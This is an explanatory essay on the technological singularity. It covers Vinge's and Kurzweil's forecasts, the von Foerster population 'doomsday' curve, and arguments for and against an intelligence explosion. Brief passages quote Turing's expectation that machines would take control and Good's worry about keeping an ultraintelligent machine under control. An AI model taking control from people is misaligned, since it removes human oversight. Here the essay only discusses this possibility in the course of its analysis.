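# The Technological Singularity and Whether Humans Must Leave Biology Behind

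## What is the singularity, and what does it have to do with the human body?

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. People who expect it disagree about when it will happen, what will cause it, and whether to welcome it. The human body is relevant because the minds driving the change might not run in living brains, or might run in brains that technology has substantially altered.

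The idea of the singularity developed alongside transhumanism, the view that humans may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits. Some transhumanists want modest improvements, such as a longer healthy life. Others hope to become posthuman. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or was made by them, and whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. It could be a person whose brain works as one system with a computer, or a robot with no living tissue.

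How far such proposals can go depends partly on what a mind requires. Philosophers use the word substrate for the physical material in which a mind's processes run, such as neurons in humans or perhaps silicon in other minds. Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on causal organisation and not on the material that carries it. A functionalist might describe pain as the state that injury typically causes and that leads to wincing and avoidance, so anything with a state in that role would have pain, whatever its substrate. Biological naturalism, which the philosopher John Searle defended, holds that consciousness depends on properties of living matter that computation alone does not reproduce. Embodiment means having a body, whether living, robotic or simulated, that senses and acts in an environment. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish these three kinds of body.

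### From an obituary to a forecast

The word "singularity" came from mathematics. The function y = 1/x has a singularity at x = 0 because y grows past every finite limit as x shrinks towards zero, and the formula gives no value at zero itself. Physicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, seems to have been among the first to apply it to history, though the evidence is one sentence in a memorial article. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about technical progress so rapid that it appeared to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, without quotation marks, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words. In it, Ulam gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines.

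In a 1951 passage collected in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the computer scientist Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also wrote that it would be the last invention humans need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that many quotations of the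 passage leave out.

The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the human body into the discussion with his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) used the retina's processing to estimate that a computer would need about ten trillion instructions per second to match the whole brain, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed in a little over twenty years. He argued that after that, humans who stayed in their brains would be spectators, and anyone who wanted to take full part in events would have to move into a machine.

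Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its name. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes his recollection of first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The *Omni* piece compared the arrival of greater intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which no outsider can see into. Vinge was complaining partly as a novelist. He wrote that a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

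### Vinge's four routes

Ten years later Vinge turned the remark into an argument, for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might come about:

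- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The interface between a person and a computer becomes so intimate that the person reasonably counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Intimate interfaces and biological improvement keep humans in the process, since the superhuman being would be an altered person. The network is a mixed case because its users would be parts of the thing that woke up, which is different from waking up themselves. Only the stand-alone computer leaves humans out entirely. Vinge's date applies to the computers, networks and interfaces, because he drew it from the steady improvement of hardware. He offered no comparable trend for biology.

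He used the term "intelligence amplification" for work on networks and interfaces, which would make humans smarter rather than create separate artificial minds, and he thought it was very likely the easier approach. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, so improving a working mind ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then building one. He pointed out that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

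The argument is appealing, but Vinge's engineering notes show that a good starting point can be hard to improve. In *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of the paper, Vinge (1993) judged that a direct brain link carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients. Plugging into the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but would require placing an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a new high-speed channel to a fully formed brain looked so much harder that he proposed animal experiments in which the hardware would be present while the embryo's brain was forming.

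He did not find amplification reassuring either. He thought enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that because humans carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, a mind engineers built from scratch might turn out kinder. Even so, the best outcome he could imagine was one in which humans became their own successors and treated unaltered people well.

Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind, greatly sped up, might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight. The distinction matters for the body because faster hardware, the easiest advantage to imagine in a machine, gives only the weak kind. In his view, most speculation about superintelligence had not gone beyond that kind.

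### Three meanings of one word

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularize the term, and he changed its meaning. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He based the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, a claim that technologies improve exponentially. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth has a shrinking doubling time, and its formula reaches infinity at a finite date, much as 1/x does at zero. Kurzweil stated that his curve has no such point, although he thinks the rate of exponential growth is itself rising. The curve would only look like a break in history to people who live and think at the present pace.

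Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* is subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. According to Penguin's summary of the sequel, Kurzweil predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and that human brains will connect directly to AI by 2045. He describes this connection as brain–computer interfaces that add "layers of virtual neurons" to the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, as quoted in Publishers Weekly's review.

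By 2007 the word "singularity" had taken on too many meanings, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted its uses into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. Its strong claim is that this change follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that minds better than ours will make a future different in kind from anything in our past. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because foreseeing what a smarter mind will do takes a mind at least as smart. Good's school, the intelligence explosion, holds that smarter minds are better at making minds smarter, so improvements in intelligence feed back on themselves. Its strong claim is that this feedback escalates to superintelligence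 before it meets any physical limit.

As Yudkowsky observed, the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, anyone who describes 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming a pace of progress that the explosion school expects smarter designers to exceed.

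The meanings also differ in what would have to happen for each to come true. Technology could keep accelerating for a long time without anything smarter than a human. Vinge thought von Neumann meant only this ordinary progress, which Vinge refused to call a singularity because for him "the superhumanity is the essence". Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described one such future, in which nobody manages to write the software for a mind, ambitious automation projects fail one after another, and chip makers lose their reason to keep improving their chips. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

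An intelligence explosion could begin with one machine, even after decades of stagnation, if that machine were good enough at designing its successor. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides this feedback into separate loops that run through software, chip technology and chip production.

Finally, a limit to prediction could arrive without an intelligence explosion, if someone built a single mind beyond ours that could not improve itself. I think the strong form of this idea, that we can foresee nothing past the limit, is the weakest of the three in the literature, because we can predict some things even when we can't predict others. Someone who cannot foresee any particular move of a strong chess program can still foresee that it will beat an amateur. Vinge did not keep to the strong form. In 1993 he forecast that posthuman minds would communicate at very high bandwidth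 and that pieces of a self would be copied and merged, yet in 2007 he told an audience that humans could no more imagine events after the Singularity than a flatworm could imagine opera. Kurzweil says that looking past the horizon is difficult but possible.

### Three claims about machines and bodies

None of these meanings settles what should become of the human body. For that, Moravec and Kurzweil both rely on three further claims, which readers tend to encounter together: machines will surpass biological minds, intelligence does not depend on a living body, and humans ought to leave their bodies. The first is a forecast. The second is a thesis about what intelligence requires. It is closely related to functionalism but narrower, because it concerns what a system can do and not whether it feels anything. The third is a value judgement, which no forecast can establish by itself.

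A person can expect a singularity without believing that humans must leave biology behind. Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines requires no change in human bodies. He was concerned with keeping the machine under control while people enjoy the results. His argument also allows the machine to have living parts. Vinge suggested research on composite systems that would rely on biological life for whatever engineers did not yet know how to put into hardware. Someone convinced that thought needs living tissue could therefore expect a superhuman machine with neurons in it and still see no reason for humans to become machines.

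Believing that minds can exist without biology doesn't commit anyone to believing that machines will overtake us, or that people must change what their own minds run on. In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, the participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates but disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority conjectured that single neurons are far more capable than most people believe, in which case the computers of the day could have fallen short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion). Vinge conceded that if they were right, the Singularity might never come.

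A person can want to leave the body even if they think that minds need living neurons and that no machine will ever match human minds. Someone who cared mainly about outliving heart disease, for example, could want their living brain transplanted into a robot body. Moravec considered this operation but rejected it because it would leave the brain's limited intelligence as it was.

Uploading, which means moving a person's mind from a brain to a computer, is more demanding because it makes sense only if minds can run on something other than living tissue. Here the recommendation does depend on the thesis about bodies. An uploaded mind could still have a body, though. Moravec's imagined patient wakes in a new robot body of a chosen style and colour, and Kurzweil expects future machine intelligence to have bodies too, some of them virtual. Both men propose giving up flesh, so an argument that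 intelligence needs some kind of body would not refute their proposals.

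## Do long-run growth trends point to a singularity?

Of the three claims, only the forecast that machines will surpass biological minds comes with dates, and most of those dates come from extending a curve. Kurzweil extends a curve through the history of technology and expects the singularity in 2045. Three researchers at the University of Illinois had earlier fitted a curve to the world's population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Their curve matched two thousand years of population estimates but still failed, for reasons that also bear on Kurzweil's forecast.

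### Kurzweil's law, step by step

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of evolution. He argues that each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses, so the process speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in improving it, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth.

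He accepts that each method, which he calls a "paradigm", grows exponentially only until it has exhausted its potential, but he argues that engineers then move to another and the growth continues. His main evidence is computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars, adjusted for inflation, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They span five paradigms: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

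This is good evidence that computation kept getting cheaper through several changes of hardware. But the law also covers technology as a whole and, before that, life on Earth. So Kurzweil needs a general measure of progress, and he uses the rate of fundamental changes in method, which he says doubles about every decade.

Kurzweil uses that doubling to derive his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If the rate doubles every ten years and rises smoothly, the century's total is (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil also thinks the acceleration is itself speeding up, which could account for the difference. But his figures probably come from plain doubling, with the rate reached at the end of each decade applied to the whole decade. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40,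 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same method reproduces his claim that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years, whereas the smooth curve gives 30.

The undefined unit matters more than the rounding. The 25 years predicted to bring a "century of progress" ran from January 2001 to January 2026, but nobody can say whether the prediction came true because nobody has defined a year of progress. Whether smartphones, gene editing and language models add up to a hundred years of progress at the 2001 pace is a subjective judgment.

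### Why an exponential has no special date

An exponential quantity N grows in proportion to itself, so dN/dt = aN for some constant a, and its doubling time stays fixed at (ln 2)/a years. The point where its curve seems to turn vertical depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on, for a total of about 18 million trillion grains. He emphasizes the second half of the board, where the numbers become very large, but the pattern is the same throughout the board, with each square holding one grain more than all the earlier squares together.

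Kurzweil's date therefore depends on how fast progress can get before unenhanced humans can no longer keep up. Steady doubling is weak evidence that progress will reach that pace by 2045. Under his rule, progress in 2045 would be about 21 times as fast as in 2001. But progress in 2001 would also have been about 21 times as fast as in 1957, and many people lived through both years without a rupture. To argue for a rupture by mid-century, he needs either progress that accelerates much faster than the doubling or minds that think faster than ours, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

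Hyperbolic growth does have a date. Suppose that growth per head rises with the size of the population, in proportion to N^(1/k) for some positive k:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN^{1+1/k}$$

Divide both sides by N^(1+1/k) and integrate:

$$N^{-1/k} = \frac{a}{k}\,(t_0 - t)$$

Here t₀ is a constant that depends on the starting point. The left-hand side is one over a power of N. It falls in a straight line as time passes and hits zero at t₀, and when one over something reaches zero, the thing itself is infinite. Solving for N gives

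$$N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}, \qquad K = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^k$$

If the population is N₁ in year t₁, the fatal year is t₀ = t₁ + (k/a)N₁^(−1/k), which is a finite number of years after t₁ for any positive a and k.

When k equals 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 32 years, the next 16, then 8, then 4, infinitely many doublings fit within 64 years. Doubling times also shrink in Kurzweil's double exponential growth, but in the long run they shrink only in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, a series whose sum grows without limit. His curve eventually grows faster than any ordinary exponential but remains finite on every date, so shrinking doubling times alone do not guarantee infinite growth by a fixed date.

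Even careful critics confuse exponential growth with hyperbolic growth. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess takes Kurzweil to mean that progress will double in fourteen years, then in seven, then in three and a half. By the fifteenth round, a doubling takes about eight hours, and Bess attributes this absurd result to exponential trends. But the sequence is hyperbolic, with a singularity 28 years after it starts. His comparison to a nuclear chain reaction holds up better, since the neutrons multiply very fast only until the reaction uses up the uranium or blows it apart.

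### The population that was to become infinite

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) applied the hyperbolic law to human population growth. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, until the population levels off along an S-shaped logistic curve. The three thought humans might be different because they communicate and form coalitions. A population that cooperates closely enough resembles a single player in a game against nature. More people could then mean better living conditions and faster growth, as the equation above assumes.

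They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the three constants by least squares. They found t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, and k = 0.990. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent. The .87 corresponds to mid-November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that the choice of day was a joke (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

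The date also seemed stable. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the formula failed for the distant past, putting the first human about 200 billion years ago, well before the universe began.

In 1960, 66.87 years remained. Raising that number to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives the formula's value for that year, 2.8 billion.

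| Start of year | Population by the formula | Doubling time by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 34 years | about 3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 14 years | just over 6 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 3.5 years | just under 8 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 5 months | over 8 billion |

By 2026 the population would have had to double in less time than a pregnancy takes.

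### Why the fit failed

The formula required the growth rate to keep rising, from about 1.5 percent a year in the early 1960s to 14 percent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at roughly 2.3 percent in 1963 and then fell, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. Yet the formula still looked accurate until about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

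The delay occurred because the real population was growing faster than the formula required in 1963. This put it slightly ahead of the curve, and it took decades of slowing growth to erase that lead. A total can stay on a curve long after the process behind it has changed, so checking the growth rate would have revealed the problem much earlier.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. IBTimes UK lists easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities as reasons. The model did not allow for this. It used the growth rate as a rough gauge of living standards, so a richer and better-connected population would grow faster. But in the later twentieth century, many populations became richer and better connected and had smaller families.

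Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is a fair criticism of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, because von Foerster and colleagues ended it by urging humanity to build a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would halve the birth rate and hold the average family to just over two children. MacEachern puts today's global birth rate at slightly under half its 1960 level, so the cut they wanted has happened, largely without the mechanism.

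When the paper appeared, mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and its authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. According to SciTechDaily, textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography then cited the equation for decades, usually at face value.

Most comment on the day was kind. MacEachern told Gibbs that he doubted the authors had ever expected humanity to end, and that the theatrical date had made a difficult mathematical article memorable. In IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall also called the projection a provocative warning, and the demographer Peter McDonald said that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. Researchers marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*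 (2026) reported their argument that a credible warning can prevent what it predicts, as with acid rain and the ozone layer, where governments acted on evidence of damage.

The feedback von Foerster described, in which more minds create the conditions for still more minds, might return if people could manufacture minds. Judging whether it would requires evidence about AI research, which two thousand years of population estimates do not provide.

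### Newer curves with nearby dates

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that some of Kurzweil's own evidence follows a hyperbola. One chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* plots 27 milestones compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis, from the first stars to the internet, against the time to the next milestone. Korotayev converted each gap into a rate, in milestones per year, and fitted a curve. A rate of 2.054 divided by the number of years remaining until 2029 fit the data almost perfectly, and an exponential fit much worse. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, which Korotayev finds odd because Kurzweil drew a hyperbola only a few pages away.

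A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave almost the same equation, with a singularity date of 2027. Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work and shared no sources, and their milestones barely match for long stretches of prehistory. Korotayev takes the similarity of their equations as a sign of a real regularity in the growth of complexity over billions of years.

The spacing of the milestones suggests that the trend could come from how people choose them. Suppose each milestone lies half as far back as the one before, at 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The milestone 400 years ago comes 200 years before the next, which is a rate of 2/400 per year. The one 200 years ago has a rate of 2/200. In general, the rate is 2 divided by the distance to the present, which is Korotayev's equation with nearly the same constant. Modis's list has similar spacing. It begins 10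 billion, 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion, 430 million and 210 million years ago, and it ends 225, 100, 50 and 5 years ago.

History may have accelerated in this way. But any list compiled by someone who knows the recent past in detail and the distant past in outline would also produce a curve that shoots upwards near the date of writing. Panov worked independently of Modis, which rules out copying, but both men were looking back from the first years of this century, so their lists could share this bias. Population estimates have their own errors, but they avoid this selection problem because demographers do not choose which people to count.

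Korotayev does not expect a take-off either. He thinks the date marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow, much as population growth did.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, examined population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He tested for hyperbolic growth by plotting 1/N, which falls in a straight line when k is 1 and reaches zero at the singularity date. The data from about 1800 to 2000 fit such a line, which reaches zero in 2030. But growth followed a much slower curve before about 1700, and it was close to exponential before 3000 BCE, when the population took nearly three thousand years to triple. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the formula describes only three unusual centuries, and von Foerster and his colleagues were mistaken to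 apply it as far back as the time of Christ.

After 2000 the points leave the line, and 1/N is no longer on course to reach zero. Yakovenko fits the bend with a formula that replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. His formula places the peak in the year the old singularity would have occurred, so the date is not an independent finding. The United Nations' 2024 projection, cited by IBTimes UK, is about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, and the UN already put the population at 8.2 billion in 2024. Yakovenko fits World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but his peak still leaves little room for growth.

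His survey of earlier work also shows that such data only loosely constrain the date of a singularity, since small changes in the assumed shape of the curve move it by decades. Johansen and Sornette fitted population figures up to 2000 with assumed singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and the exponent k came out at 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively.

### Does another paradigm always come along?

The usual objection to extending any growth curve is that real growth levels off in an S-curve. Kurzweil's law allows for this by holding that each paradigm levels off and the next one takes over. The five generations of computing hardware he cites support this claim and make a sixth plausible but not certain.

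Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned in much the same way. They noted that humanity had passed through several technological revolutions in two thousand years with little effect on the growth curve. They concluded "with considerable confidence" that what they called the principle of adequate technology, having held for over a hundred generations, would hold for at least three more. In a sense it did hold, because a factor their equation left out, rather than food production, ended the trend within a generation. A long record of overcoming one kind of limit is weak evidence about limits of another kind. For computing, those might be the cost of factories, the supply of electricity, or people's willingness to keep paying.

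Kurzweil's description of the computing trend has also changed. In 2001 he stressed that the line on his logarithmic graph bent upwards. In June 2024, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called it "an absolutely straight line". A straight line on that scale is ordinary exponential growth, without the extra acceleration he once thought he saw in the computer data. He said a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion on the latest machine, about eighty years later, which is one doubling every year and a half. Had computation per dollar doubled every year from 1966 onwards, the pace he described in 2001, a dollar would have bought tens of thousands of times more by the time of the interview than he reported, though the comparison is rough because the two graphs may use different machines.

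### Kurzweil's dates so far

Kurzweil has made many dated forecasts. The ones below come from the 2001 essay and his recent interviews, a sample too small and uneven for calculating a success rate.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law ends as transistors approach a few atoms in width | by 2019 | Too early: chipmakers have kept fitting in more transistors, though more slowly |
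| A century of progress at the rate of 2001 | 2026 | Impossible to score without a unit of progress |
| AI passes the Turing test and can do anything a human can | 2029 | Open, and far more plausible than when he made it |
| Medicine adds a year of life expectancy for every year that passes | 2029–2035 | Open |
| Solar and wind supply all energy | about 2034 | Open, but his own growth rate looks too slow |
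| Singularity | 2045 | Open |

He told Science Friday that output from solar and wind was doubling every four years, so they would supply all the world's energy in about ten years. At that rate, output would grow less than sixfold in ten years. The forecast could hold only if solar and wind already supplied more than a sixth of the world's energy in 2024, and they did not. He has since become more exact about ageing. *Will aging end by 2032?* in The News International reports that he named 2032 as the year when medical progress begins to outpace it.

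Kurzweil's strongest forecast, made in 1999, is that AI will reach human level by 2029. He says a conference at Stanford then drew about a thousand people, who agreed that it would happen but guessed on average that it would take a hundred years. Nobody there expected it within thirty. AI systems now do so much skilled intellectual work that his date looks, if anything, cautious for work done at a computer. In the 2024 interview, he kept the 2029 date but added that it "probably will happen sooner".

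He took the date from the computing graph by estimating that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second and reading off when that would become affordable. If he turns out to be right, that will support using cheap computation as a guide to AI, but it won't do much to support a general law of evolution, which played little part in his calculation.

He kept his 2045 forecast in the same interview, but the graph supports it less because it depends on linking brains to computers in the cloud. Cheaper computation makes the cloud more powerful but does not increase the bandwidth of the link, which on this account is the limiting factor.

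## Would self-improving machines set off an intelligence explosion?

Reaching the singularity by a date like Kurzweil's 2045 requires progress to accelerate faster than steady doubling allows, and an intelligence explosion is the usual explanation of how it could. Evidence for this has to come from research itself, because the argument depends on how much progress a given amount of thinking produces and how much of that thinking machines can do.

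### From Good's sentence to Chalmers's premises

An ultraintelligent machine that could design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, although Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow. Each improvement could be smaller than the last. If the second machine were 10 percent better than the first, the third 5 percent better than the second, and each later gain half the one before, the machines could keep improving forever without ever becoming 22 percent better than the first.

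In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully. He distinguished AI, or human-level machine intelligence, from AI+, which exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will soon follow, and that AI++ will come soon after that. Each premise holds "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing gets in the way, such as a war or a decision to stop. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers gave a talk on this argument without defining any of the three terms. The mouse comparison does define AI++, but nobody has a unit for measuring the gap.

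The argument depends mainly on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supports this step with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose humans can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes 73 generations. If each generation took a year, growth would be exponential but the gain would take 73 years, so the argument also requires the generations to come quickly.

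Chalmers thought that denying the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. In his 2012 reply to a symposium of 26 contributions, he said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

His own evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one data point from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The comparison also treats intelligence as design ability, though some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have done what he did. And Turing's machines had no evident ability to design anything, so the example doesn't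 show one generation of machines designing the next.

### When does the feedback speed up?

Economists who study innovation have a simple model of research that makes the disagreement exact. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful thinking a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of S is then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

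Here a is a constant, and λ is the return to research effort, which is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in each other's way. The parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

While humans do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it, R rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting S for R makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, that is, when r = λ/β is above 1.

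With λ (the effect of adding researchers) at 0.6 and β (the effect of problems getting harder) at 0.5, each doubling of the software doubles the number of AI researchers, which raises the pace of progress by 52 percent. Harder problems then cut that faster pace by 29 percent. The pace ends up about 7 percent higher, so the next doubling takes about 7 percent less time. If β is 0.75, harder problems cut the pace by 41 percent, and the next doubling takes 11 percent longer.

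| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, in lengths of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | the same | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 16.7 |

Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to the middle row, exactly on the line between acceleration and slowdown. The top row is the hyperbolic growth that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to population. The formula for that row reaches infinity after about fifteen times the length of the first doubling.

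But the explosion in the top row is slow. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take three-quarters as long as they would under steady growth. If the first doubling took six months, the thousandfold gain would take a little under four years. Even in the bottom row, it would take just over eight, because growth with r below 1 slows but never stops. The usual question, whether r is above or below 1, matters less over the first few years than how quickly the first doubling happens.

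The dramatic scenarios require a much larger λ − β. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and his formula gives infinity at 18 months. To match those figures, λ − β in the formula above must be about 0.78. If λ is at most 1, β can be no higher than 0.22, so ideas would have to get harder to find only very slowly.

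### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the assumptions about growth. He rejects the hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history, with machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. He thinks claims of faster growth sustained for that long are so improbable at the outset that they need many excellent reasons to support them.

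Thorstad's most important reason for doubting an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easier ones first. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, and Moore's law held only because the industry spent so much more on research. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so handing them to machines will not remove it.

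Defenders of the explosion accept all this, since β represents it. The chip example is also weaker evidence for Thorstad's view than it seems. Under Moore's law, transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. If growth was steady, the formula gives an r of about 5. Chips did not design their successors, and building factories takes years however clever the designer is. Still, the example shows that research productivity can fall sharply in a field where r is well above 1.

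Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Thorstad argues that nobody could make mines, chip plants, capital equipment or power supplies thousands of times more efficient overnight.

The model above leaves this out because it treats thinking as the only input to research. AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Suppose research effort depends equally on the number of researchers and on a fixed supply of chips, so that R grows only as the square root of S. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent falls from 0.1 to −0.2. Each doubling then takes about 15 percent longer than the last, so the model predicts a slowdown instead of an explosion. Better software might loosen this limit by reducing the computing each experiment needs or by helping researchers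 choose better experiments.

Physical limits will eventually matter. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that pushing more energy through a chip overheats it. But the strength of this objection depends on when such limits stop growth. If they do so only after machines have far surpassed humans, they would contradict only the versions of the hypothesis that need growth to continue for many more orders of magnitude.

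His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chess and Go programs, protein-folding software and weather forecasts have all improved at a roughly steady rate while the computing power they used grew exponentially. If intelligence rose in proportion to computing power, he says, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he doubts anyone believes.

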